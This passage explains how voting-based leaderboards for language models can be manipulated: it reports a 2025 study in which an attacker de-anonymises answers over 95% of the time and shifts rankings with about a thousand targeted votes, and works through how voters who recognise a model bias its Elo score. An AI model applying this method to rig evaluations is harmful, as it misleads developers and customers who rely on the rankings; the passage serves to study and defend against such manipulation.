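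In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Yangsibo Huang, Milad Nasr and colleagues (2025) could correctly identify the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. In their offline simulation of a voting-based leaderboard, an attacker who used this ability to vote for or against a chosen model could change the rankings with roughly a thousand votes.

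Voters who recognise a model can distort a leaderboard's results even without an organised attack. Suppose two models are equally good, but 10% of voters recognise one of them and always vote for it. That model will win 55% of the time instead of 50%. This is a lead of about 35 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess that such leaderboards have used.

Model developers and their customers have an interest in keeping these votes blind, since the rankings influence what people buy. Voters can fairly prefer an answer for its style, even a familiar one, but they shouldn't choose it because they favour the company. Sun and colleagues found that word choice alone is enough to identify the source of most answers, so an organiser can't easily prevent votes for the company by removing headings and bold type.
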